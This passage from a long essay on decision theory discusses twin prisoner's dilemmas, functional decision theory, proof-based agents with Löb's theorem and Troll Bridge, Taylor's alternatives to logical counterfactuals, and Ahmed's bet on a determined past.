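Matching does not always amount to control. Two identical clocks started together will strike twelve together, but neither controls the other. Matching is also symmetrical, so if it gives the agent control over what is written on the copy's board, it gives the copy control over what is written on hers. Defenders of non-causal control can accept the symmetry and reply that the agent has options, whereas clocks do not. On Schwarz's account, she can draw a horse because some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to draw one. If the copy remains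 a copy, it shares that variation and draws a horse too. But this assumes that the difference in her comes from a difference in the original program, and Schwarz thought we should probably exclude such backtracking. If we do, her beliefs and desires vary while the copy's stay the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that causal theorists are then reasoning about impossible situations, because the agent must imagine that a perfect predictor, or a perfect copy, goes wrong at the moment she chooses. Causal theorists can reply that we often suppose things this way. When we ask what would have happened if a light had been off, we don't usually imagine changes to everything that led someone to switch it on. Still, the twins case is harder for them than Newcomb's problem, because the supposition conflicts with logic and not only with a predictor's good record.

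The tickle defence doesn't help here either. A slip may be weak evidence of what a predictor wrote down, but exact copies make the same slips. However well an agent knows her beliefs and desires, her choice remains perfect evidence of her copy's choice until she knows what she will do.

Those who say she controls the copy's choice agree with their opponents that nothing travels between the rooms, and that cooperating doesn't turn a defecting copy into a cooperating one. The two sides disagree about whether the agent, while deliberating, should hold the copy's choice fixed or treat it as varying with her own. Some critics would rather call this correlation than control. Others accept the verdict about the twins but think causal theory is reliable wherever nothing predicts or duplicates the agent's choice, much as Newtonian mechanics is reliable within a certain domain. They think it takes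 something unusual, like deliberate copying, to leave that domain. If they are right, non-causal control is rare, but they concede that causal influence isn't all that matters to a choice.

### One body or one computation

Perhaps the whiteboards seem uncanny only because we picture the agent as one of two bodies. A functional decision theorist can say that the agent is the computation, which is running in both rooms. On this view, the computation moves an arm in each room by ordinary causes, so nothing acts at a distance and neither body controls the other. Until the agent sees something that the copy doesn't, there is no further fact about which of the two she is.

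The shared computation may be much smaller than a mind. Two strangers playing a simple game might do the same short calculation about the payoffs and so make the same move. They would probably fail if they also had to draw matching pictures, because a drawing depends on much else about a person. On this view, the short calculation controls both moves, and it would be misleading to say that one stranger controls the other.

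This removes most of the mystery, but it makes the agent's selfishness hard to interpret, because if she is the computation in both rooms, it is unclear which money counts as hers. If the money in both rooms counts, cooperating yields $2,000,000 and defecting yields $2,000. A causal theorist who thought of herself this way would cooperate too, so the theories would no longer disagree about the case. If only the money in one room counts, she is a particular copy again, and the other copy's choice is still outside her.

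### Functional decision theory

According to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent should think of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. She should consider what would follow from each possible output and choose the one with the best results. Because the twins share the same computation, both would cooperate if the function returned "cooperate", so she cooperates.

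Functional decision theory relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. When two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048 and one displays 7336, the other will too, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common maker. The colours of two calculators that happen to be pink are not related in this way, because if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

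Functional decision theorists therefore treat a predictor differently from a gene. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box because a predictor who models her reasoning is computing her decision function, at least approximately. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, she smokes, because the gene doesn't compute that function.

A blackmail case separates the functional reading from the evidential one more cleanly, because self-knowledge doesn't remove the correlation. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two situations: she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and would refuse. Given the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so the evidential theorist pays. But people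 disposed to pay have termites as often as people disposed to refuse. The disposition affects only when the letter comes, and the payer loses $1,000 each time it does. Functional and causal theorists therefore both refuse to pay.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue explicitly that an agent who is free to cooperate or defect controls her algorithm's output, and therefore also controls the output of her twin's algorithm, "because those are the same algorithm". This inference is sound if she controls the output of the algorithm itself. But her freedom to cooperate or defect shows only that she controls what happens in her own room, just as someone who tampers with a calculator controls what it displays but not the sum of 6288 and 1048.

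The theory also has a technical difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as its main drawback. If the function returns "cooperate", it does so necessarily. To evaluate defecting, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory.

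Schwarz thinks the difficulty is more serious. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he observes that when mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An agent who reasoned this way could conclude both that the copy would defect if her function returned "defect" and that it would cooperate. He asks why she shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who defects, which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which she imagines using a different function. They reply that she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function responding as if that function had behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

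Schwarz would defect against a twin, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He suggests that an agent who cares about her twin has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. With the payoffs above, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives the copy $1,000,000, so she only needs to value a dollar for the copy at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. That might explain why cooperating seems so sensible, since few of us would be indifferent to a twin, but it doesn't settle what a wholly selfish program should do.

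### Setting a decision or setting the rule behind it

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state exactly how the theories differ. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Intervening on a variable, written "do", means setting its value, cutting the arrows into it and recalculating everything downstream. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each original variable to represent the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does given what she observes.

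Let D be the agent's decision, R the rule behind it and U her utility. Leaving observations aside, each theory calculates an expected utility:

Evidential: E[U | D = d]

Causal: E[U | do(D = d)]

Functional: E[U | do(R = r)], on a graph that includes logical dependence

In the twins case, the source code influences both the agent's rule, R, and the copy's rule, and each rule influences the decision of the one who follows it. The evidential theorist conditions on the agent's decision, D, which is evidence about R, and therefore about the source code, the copy's rule and the copy's decision. The causal theorist sets D by intervention, which cuts the arrow from R to D, so the copy's decision keeps its original probability.

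Whether setting R makes her cooperate depends on how she understands a change in the rule. If she imagines that the source code compiles differently on her machine alone, the copy's rule stays as it was and she still does better by defecting. She cooperates only if she imagines that the code compiles differently wherever it runs. To represent this second case, the graph needs an arrow from her rule to the copy's rule, which stands for a logical connection instead of a physical one.

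MacDermott and colleagues also separate theories by whether the agent conditions on what she has observed. They call a theory "updateful" if she does, and "updateless" if she instead evaluates whole rules. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential, updateful | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
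| Causal, updateful | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, updateful | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

The usual form of functional decision theory is updateless, so it recommends taking only one box even when both are transparent. An updateless causal theorist also takes one box, because the predictor's forecast depends physically on her rule, but she defects against her twin. The twin case is therefore the only one of the three in which the logical arrow changes the choice of an updateless agent who intervenes on her rule.

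The graph shows where the theories differ, but it doesn't justify the arrow. MacDermott and colleagues draw the arrow from the agent's point of view, and a graph drawn from the copy's point of view would reverse it. Nobody knows what experiment would reveal a logical dependence, whereas a causal theorist, as they also point out, can in principle learn what she needs to know from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to agents like her.

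### Near-copies, different inputs and lookalikes

Real copies might contain errors. Suppose there is a probability k that the other program still computes the agent's decision function, and that otherwise its choice has nothing to do with hers. Cooperating costs her $1,000 and is worth k × $1,000,000, so functional theory recommends cooperating whenever k is above 0.001. The whiteboards would stop matching long before k fell that low, because a small error could change a drawing without affecting a decision about a million dollars. This weakens the feeling of control, which is strongest when the copy matches everything she does, even on a whim. But for her choice, it matters only whether the copy makes the same decision about the money.

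Some defenders of cooperation deal with imperfect copies by separating two cases, according to whether the copy's choice matches the agent's. They argue that the agent should cooperate if the choices match, and that the theories disagree only in that case. A causal theorist won't accept this division because she holds the copy's choice fixed. If the copy defects, the agent matches it by defecting and fails to match it by cooperating. Whether the choices match therefore depends on the agent's act, so it can't be treated as a background fact with a fixed probability.

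Soares and Levinstein let the twin run only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm and concede that a full theory would have to specify when two algorithms are similar enough.

Identical programs can still fail to cooperate when their inputs differ. Suppose one copy wears a red hat and the other a blue one. The program might ignore hats, but it could also cooperate in blue and defect in red. If the agent in the red hat supposes that only the program's output for red hats changes, the output for blue hats stays fixed and she should defect. The agent in the blue hat can reason likewise, and each ends up with $1,000. To avoid this, they must evaluate rules that cover both hat colours, without conditioning on the colour of their own hats. Cooperating in either hat is then worth $1,000,000, whereas cooperating in blue and defecting in red is worth $500,500 on average, since a copy is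 equally likely to end up in either hat. A light that tells one copy that the other has already chosen could matter more than a hat, because some programs would treat it as a reason to defect.

Schwarz gives an example that tests how far an agent's control extends if the same function can run on different inputs. A person is deciding whether to have a child and knows that a child would make her life miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist in misery than not exist. The theory therefore recommends having the child. To follow it, she has to treat her father's long-past decision as if it varied with hers, and she ends up worse off than a causal theorist in the same position.

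The other extreme is a stranger who has merely made the same choice as the agent in 99 of 100 earlier games. If the match was a coincidence, like the colour of the calculators, it is no evidence about the next game, and all three theories recommend defecting. If it was due to a similar upbringing, the agent's choice may still be evidence about the stranger's even after she has examined her own reasons, in which case the evidential theorist cooperates. The functional theorist has to know what the upbringing did, which the record of the 100 games may not reveal. She should cooperate if it taught them both to reason in the same way, since the stranger is then a near-copy, but defect if it only gave them similar impulses, as in the smoking gene case.

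## Control by proof

Functional decision theory relies on impossible suppositions about what an agent's decision function returns. In 2010, Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev described a program on the internet forum LessWrong that doesn't need them. It searches for ordinary mathematical proofs of statements such as "if I return 1, the world returns $1,000,000", and takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

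### A world with nothing to adjust

Someone who controls a furnace usually has a dial to turn and some idea of how the temperature depends on it. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) considers what control means when there is no input to adjust, using constant programs as examples. These programs take no input, so their code alone determines their output.

Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem uses two such programs. Agent returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. World runs Agent twice, first to determine whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000 and then to determine which boxes Agent takes, and returns the payout. Agent can read the source code of both programs and is meant to maximize World's output. But Agent has no variable to set, because the code already determines that output.

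Nesov argues that the description of the problem should not specify how World depends on Agent, and that Agent has to work this out. World runs Agent in two places, but a programmer could paste Agent's code into those places with nothing to mark where it begins or ends. The predictor could also be a different program that provably gives the same output as Agent but looks nothing like it. In that case, if Agent counted only the line that mentions it by name as under its control, it would overlook the prediction.

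Nesov's account relies on the fact that an output can be fixed without being known. Agent normally can't tell in advance what it will return, but it can make "Agent returns 1" true by returning 1. Anything that follows from that statement is then also true, including facts about World's output. Nesov calls this ambient control because Agent exercises it from no particular place. It extends to every part of the world whose behaviour follows from what Agent returns.

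Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gives a procedure for exercising this kind of control:

1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if Agent returns A, World returns U".
2. When the search ends, pick out the proven statement with the largest U.
3. Return the A in that statement.

In Newcomb's problem, Agent can prove that if it returns 1, World fills the opaque box and returns $1,000,000. It can also prove that if it returns 2, World leaves the box empty and returns $1,000. Neither proof requires Agent to examine its own code. Agent returns 1 because the first payoff is higher, and World returns $1,000,000.

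The second statement has a false antecedent, since Agent doesn't return 2. In the logic used for these proofs, "if p, then q" means only that p is false or q is true, so it is true whenever p is false. "If Agent returns 2, World returns a trillion dollars" is therefore also true. If Agent could prove this, it would take both boxes.

Slepnev argues that Agent can't prove two different payoffs for the same action. If it could, it could also prove that the action leads to a contradiction and, since anything follows from a contradiction, to an enormous payoff. Agent would then choose that action, and World would have to return two different numbers, which would make the axioms of arithmetic inconsistent. The argument assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the search has room for the extra steps. It partly answers Schwarz's worry that an agent who supposes something impossible could conclude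 that her copy would both cooperate and defect.

The procedure also avoids a difficulty with causal graphs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) say in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that it isn't clear how to represent logical relations in such a graph, or how changing one node should affect the others. An agent that searches for proofs can reason about what follows from its choice without first finding itself in the world.

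However, Slepnev's argument guarantees only that Agent gets the payoff it has proved for the action it chooses, not that a rejected action would have led to the payoff proved for it. A comment under Slepnev's post illustrates the gap with an agent that acts on probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose World returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. A badly designed module assigns 99% probability to "if I return 1, World returns 1" and to "if I return 2, World returns 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first because its antecedent is false, but by relying on them the agent gets 995 less than it could have. Requiring proof is supposed to prevent this, because an agent that doesn't know what it will do normally can't prove a conditional just by proving its antecedent false.

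### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a case in which it can. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about the money. If it can prove that it will take the $5, it can prove anything at all about taking the $10, including that it would then get nothing. That looks like a reason to take the $5. (The evidential formula is no help either, because the agent's act probability for taking the $10 is zero.)

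The agent in their example searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, though one would expect it to find none.

The explanation depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a system of axioms to be able to prove, of any statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove this about P only if it can prove P itself. In symbols, with □P meaning "P is provable":

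□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the search finds a proof that favours the $5, and the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true because its antecedent is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

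The axioms are enough to prove the conclusion in step 5, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. Its conclusion is true, but only because the agent acts on it. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent has made no mistake in its logic.

They admit that they rigged the example slightly, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. If it tried short proofs first and acted on whatever it found, it would take the $10, because the correct proofs about this simple world are very short. But a programmer could replace the world with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, which would make the correct proofs longer and leave the spurious one about the same length.

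Slepnev's procedure gives better protection because it compares all the payoffs the agent has proved and picks the action with the largest one. If the agent could prove that it would take the $5, it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to a fortune, and it would take the $10. The chicken rule is another safeguard. It requires an agent to take an action immediately if it proves that it won't take that action. An agent that follows this rule can never prove that it won't take a given action, as long as its axioms are consistent.

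Uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still find the spurious proof about the cases in which it does. If the agent is uncertain about its hardware, it can use the evidential formula, but the answers may be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is malfunctioning and will probably do other foolish things, so going right looks terrible whatever lies along that path. Demski and Garrabrant say something has gone wrong if this is why the agent always goes left.

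They also consider making the agent occasionally try each action at random to learn what it leads to. This often works if the agent can't predict when it will experiment, but it can still give misleading results. In their example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, but would not hire an agent that steals as a matter of course. The agent therefore can't learn from the experiment what would happen if it chose to steal.

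Forbidding conclusions that become true because an agent acts on them can't solve the problem, since some of these conclusions are useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies Löb's theorem to programs that read each other's source code. In a simple case, each of two programs cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. If it is provable that both cooperate, each finds the proof it needs and both do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, their cooperation is therefore provable. Unlike the twins, the programs needn't be copies of each other, and neither can be exploited. Their reasoning has the same structure as the reasoning that leads the other agent to take $5.

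### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski, who credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a harder case in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent can wade through the stream instead. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading is worth 0.

In the first version, a dumb reason is one based on inconsistent logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and those axioms are inconsistent. Nearly everybody believes the axioms are consistent, and if they are, the bridge is safe. The agent follows a version of Slepnev's procedure that avoids the mistake with the $5. It crosses only if it has proved a payoff for crossing that is at least as good as any it has proved for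 wading.

Such an agent can't prove that the bridge is safe, because it would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent. That amounts to proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which, by Löb's theorem, it could prove only if it could also prove that 0 = 1. Surprisingly, the agent can prove that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

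1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. So the axioms prove two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore prove that the agent does not cross.
3. The axioms also prove that the agent found its proof of the better payoff, and that an agent with such a proof crosses. So they prove that it does cross.
4. The axioms are therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
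5. So if C is provable, C is true.

By Löb's theorem, C is provable. The agent finds the proof, also proves that wading pays 0, and wades.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would lead to an explosion, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proof can't cross a bridge whose safety it can't prove.

In his second version, the agent weighs probabilities, so its refusal is harder to excuse. It assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and takes the action with the higher evidential value. It also follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if its credence that it will cross is 0. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose again that C is provable and that the agent crosses. Crossing has an expected value of −10, which is worse than wading, so the agent must be crossing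 because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, C is therefore provable here too, and the agent refuses to cross.

If the agent gave a credence of 0.001 to being blown up, crossing would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But it never makes this calculation, because it is certain that it would be blown up if it crossed. It would refuse even if being blown up meant a loss of only 0.000001. According to Demski, an agent that learns about logic gradually might cross safely for a long time and still stop once it found the proof.

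A reader suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof. Demski replies that the agent would need a way to tell which thoughts to avoid. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs had become reliable. Dropping the chicken rule would make the spurious proofs about the $5 possible again.

### Is consistency up to the agent?

The agent can prove that if it crosses the bridge, its axioms are inconsistent, so it does not cross. Demski says the agent is reasoning as if it could control whether arithmetic is consistent. In his view, whether the case counts against proof-based procedures depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable to reason this way.

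He compares an inconsistency in the agent's axioms to the smoking gene, since it would make the agent cross and also make the bridge blow up. The agent refuses to cross for much the same reason that a naive evidential theorist refuses to smoke. Each adds the act to what it already knows and looks at what follows. But the tickle defence does not work at the bridge, because the agent already has its complete source code and still cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, however closely it examines itself.

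Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think it is wrong to say the agent has control. One compares the agent to a man who jumps off a roof only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise. The man doesn't choose whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Another reader says that the consistency of the axioms controls what the agent does, not the other way round. On this view, an onlooker who sees the agent start to cross should use the implication from crossing to an explosion to predict one, but the agent shouldn't use it when deciding. Demski largely agrees, and means only that the agent acts as if it had control, as causal theorists say of evidential theorists who take one box.

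Other readers defend the agent's reasoning. One argues informally that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Another imagines the agent insisting that it controls whether arithmetic is consistent, because arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent did something its source code implies it won't do. Demski doesn't think this is absurd in itself, but he finds it absurd for the agent to be sure of an explosion when, in a sense, its only reason is that it is sure. He also points out that this way of thinking leads to poor results.

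Demski tries to isolate the mistake with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should not make the move. Demski concedes that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after a move that looks bad, and that this is a mistake only if the move looks bad solely because she expects to play badly after it. He allows that the agent that demands proof may be reasoning sensibly, since it has an independent reason not to cross. He still thinks the agent that weighs probabilities is reasoning in a circle, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

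The case is awkward for Nesov because, if an agent controls whatever follows from a statement about what it does, then it controls the consistency of arithmetic in the same sense in which Agent controls the million dollars. In Newcomb's problem, Agent acts on a conditional whose antecedent it makes true, and it gets the million. At the bridge, the conditional about the explosion affects the decision although the agent never makes its antecedent true, but this difference doesn't help Nesov much. Slepnev's guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover rejected actions, and the agent gets the 0 it proved that wading yields.

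Demski's own solution is for an agent to learn from experience what to expect from its actions, even where those expectations conflict with what it can prove. An agent that had crossed many similar bridges could then keep crossing them. The drawback is that it may prove that crossing leads to disaster and still not expect disaster when it considers crossing.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, thinks the mistake is to reason about impossible actions at all. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. But when it acted, it believed that it could have taken action Y. If that belief was correct, there should be a possible world in which it takes Y. In that world, A would have to output Y, although A outputs X as a matter of logic. Taylor calls such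 a world a logical counterfactual and doubts that a satisfactory theory of one is possible, since reasoning about it must eventually lead to a contradiction.

Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. Before it acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can prove conditionals about each action and choose the one with the best guaranteed result, as in Slepnev's procedure. Once it knows that it took X, every conditional that begins "if I take Y" is trivially true and therefore useless.

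On this view, an agent has options only as long as it doesn't know what it will do. An onlooker with more computing power might already know that the robot will take X, and so see no choice. Taylor regards this relativism as the main drawback, because one agent can't easily judge whether another chose well. Spurious proofs can also mislead the agent, so it probably needs the chicken rule, which brings back the troll problem.

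The second alternative, which she prefers, is policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies what an agent does after each possible series of observations, and source code is one way to implement a policy. The same code can't implement two different policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y on learning that its code was A, it would have had some other code, B, and would never have learned that its code was A. The robot can therefore consider a different action without imagining that A outputs something it doesn't.

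This blocks the spurious proof about the $5. A proof that code A takes the $5 leaves open what happens if the agent takes the $10, because then its code isn't A. Taylor therefore thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary. Whether the troll is still a problem depends on which other code the agent imagines having, and Taylor has no complete theory of how to choose that code.

In the discussion under Taylor's post, Demski objects that the worlds in which the agent has different code may be too unlike the real one to be a useful guide. Suppose an agent has repeatedly found that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. A world in which its programming makes it go right despite that experience might be a strange one, where going right is likely to pay $100. The agent might then go right in the hope of being in that world. Taylor accepts that this is a problem, but finds it easier to imagine that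 the agent was not built to maximise its payoff than that one that was would choose $5 over $10.

Taylor also expects her proposal to have much in common with evidential theory, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Her proposal also has implications for what happened before the agent's code was written. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have been different before they wrote it. She accepts this and says the difference might go back to a random event, the initial conditions of the universe or even the laws of physics.

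## Bets on a determined past

Taylor accepts that if her robot had acted differently, the beginning of the universe might have been different. This would rarely affect a choice, because hardly anyone cares how the first particles were arranged. The philosopher Arif Ahmed invented a bet that gives someone a reason to care.

### A bet that always loses

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a proposition, P, written on a slip of paper in his pocket. Suzie must take one of two bets on P. With Bet 1, she wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. With Bet 2, she wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false.

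| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Before Suzie chooses, Billy tells her that P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. She believes him. She is also a determinist, who thinks the past and the laws of nature settle everything she does, but she thinks she is free to take either bet.

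If she takes Bet 2, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, the past determined that choice instead, so P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out in advance, so the evidential value of Bet 1 is −1 and that of Bet 2 is 1.

The causal formula uses a single credence in P for both bets, since nothing she does now affects yesterday. Call it p:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

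U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1's causal value is $9 higher than Bet 2's for every value of p. If p is 0.5, for example, the causal values are $4.50 for Bet 1 and −$4.50 for Bet 2, even though Suzie is certain that she would lose a dollar if she took Bet 1.

In Ahmed's more exact version of the case, Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand. To work out what would happen if she raised it, causal theorists usually follow David Lewis and consider possible worlds that match ours until shortly before the act. If she in fact lowers her hand, these worlds then depart from ours through a "small miracle" that breaks our laws, such as the firing of a neuron that did not actually fire. They share our Christmas Day,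 so P is true in all of them if it is true in ours. Suzie could win the $10 only in a world where the past determined that she would lower her hand and she raised it anyway.

Bet 1 is therefore equivalent to a ten-to-one bet that the laws of nature are about to be broken, and Suzie is certain they are not.

The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed thinks it is harder for causal theorists to accept. Everyone he asked preferred Bet 2, including causal theorists, who insisted that their theory does not recommend Bet 1. It would also be very strange to believe that a perfect predictor has filled two boxes for you, whereas many sensible people are determinists. Finally, a two-boxer is sure of at least $1,000, but someone who takes Bet 1 is sure to lose, so a bookmaker could take a dollar from her every time he offered the bet.

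One might object that two of the results in the table can't occur. Without them, only a loss of $1 and a gain of $1 remain, and the causal theorist can take Bet 2. Ahmed replies that the causal theorist's own formula includes those results, because it gives winning $10 the same weight as her credence in P, as long as she has some. Causal theorists also counted impossible results when they defected against an exact copy, so they can't easily exclude them here.

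### Three theses about control

The bet makes it possible to separate three theses that are easy to run together:

- The act requirement: an agent controls an outcome by an act only if she controls the act.
- The source requirement: an agent controls her act only if she also controls whatever settles it.
- The guarantee thesis: if an agent controls an act, she also controls whatever the act guarantees.

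The act requirement is hard to dispute. If a man could not help sneezing and his sneeze woke a baby, he didn't control whether the baby woke.

The source requirement expresses a familiar worry about free will, which Jenann Ismael describes and then answers in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*. Even if you act as you choose, your choices have causes, and those causes have earlier causes, going back to before you were born. If the earliest state of the universe made your act inevitable, you seem to have been no more free to do otherwise than a leaf is to blow against the wind.

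The guarantee thesis is too broad. Raising your hand guarantees that you have a hand, and also that two and two make four, but you control neither. On a better version, you control whether something is so if one of your options guarantees that it is and another guarantees that it isn't. You then don't control whether you have a hand, because keeping still doesn't guarantee that you lack one. Suzie does control whether P is true, since lowering her hand guarantees that it is and raising it guarantees that it isn't.

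Given determinism, the source requirement leads to the conclusion that Suzie controls nothing:

1. The state of the world in 10 million BC, together with the laws, settles whether she lowers her hand.
2. She controls neither that state nor the laws.
3. So, by the source requirement, she doesn't control whether she lowers her hand.
4. So, by the act requirement, she controls no outcome by lowering or raising it.

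The same argument applies to everything anyone does. The guarantee thesis leads in the opposite direction. If Suzie controls whether she lowers her hand, and P is true if she does and false if she doesn't, then she controls whether P is true, even though P is about the world in 10 million BC.

The source requirement goes from a lack of control over the past to a lack of control over the act, while the guarantee thesis goes from control over the act to control over the past. The two are consistent, but someone who accepts both must say that either Suzie's act and P are both up to her or neither is. The table shows the possible combinations for someone who accepts the act requirement and determinism.

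| Source requirement | Guarantee thesis | What Suzie controls | Which bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Accept | Her act and P, or neither | Bet 2, or no advice |
| Accept | Reject | Nothing | No advice |
| Reject | Accept | Her act and P | Bet 2 |
| Reject | Reject | Her act but not P | Bet 1, by the usual causal formula |

All four are consistent, but they have different drawbacks. If Suzie controls nothing, decision theory doesn't apply to her or to anyone else in a deterministic world. Ahmed answers that decision theory is meant to apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not they are free in some stricter sense. If causal theory can't do that, he would prefer a theory that can.

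He also argues that giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the laws are chancy, and Q is a fact about the remote past that is 20% likely if Suzie takes the first of two new bets and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first bet is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so the causal theorist takes it. Its evidential value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20, while the second bet's is +$0.20. This version is less embarrassing for the causal theorist, since she might win, and a convinced two-boxer can treat it as another Newcomb problem.

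On the evidential reading, Suzie controls P. Her credence in P is 1 conditional on lowering her hand and 0 conditional on raising it, and the same will be true of anything that one option guarantees and another rules out. The evidential reading therefore implies the guarantee thesis in its narrower form. It can also accept a modest version of the source requirement, since P is the least that has to be true of the past for the laws to settle that she lowers her hand, and she controls P in the evidential sense. (She doesn't choose the exact state of the world in 10 million BC, because many different states would have led to the same movement.)

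Ahmed accepts that an agent chooses between whole histories, including their pasts. He thinks we should picture the options as roads that were separate all along, and that it is misleading to picture a fork in a single road. The histories usually differ in their remote past only in microscopic ways that nobody minds.

A causal theorist who thinks determinists can make choices has to reject the source requirement. This is defensible, because the hiker at Schwarz's junction controls which way she turns in an ordinary sense, whatever caused her beliefs and desires. The theorist also rejects the guarantee thesis, since P is in the past, but then she needs some way to avoid Bet 1.

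One way is to adopt a theory of causation on which P does depend causally on Suzie's act. Peter Menzies and Huw Price once proposed that an event depends causally on an act if the two remain correlated when we suppose that a free agent directly controls the act. Ahmed says that on this theory, every human action in a deterministic world is a cause of everything that determined it. He doubts that this is still a theory of causation. He has no further argument against those who disagree, and invites them to conclude that everything we do influences the distant past.

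### Holding the past and the laws fixed

Causal theorists tell an agent to hold fixed whatever she can't causally affect. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains why Suzie can't do this. She has no causal control over the past or the laws, but together they entail what she does, so holding both fixed also fixes her action. The facts outside her causal control are therefore not "closed under logical consequence", because they entail a fact that she does causally control. A causal theorist who rejects the source requirement has to accept this anyway, and must then decide which of the facts outside Suzie's control not to hold fixed.

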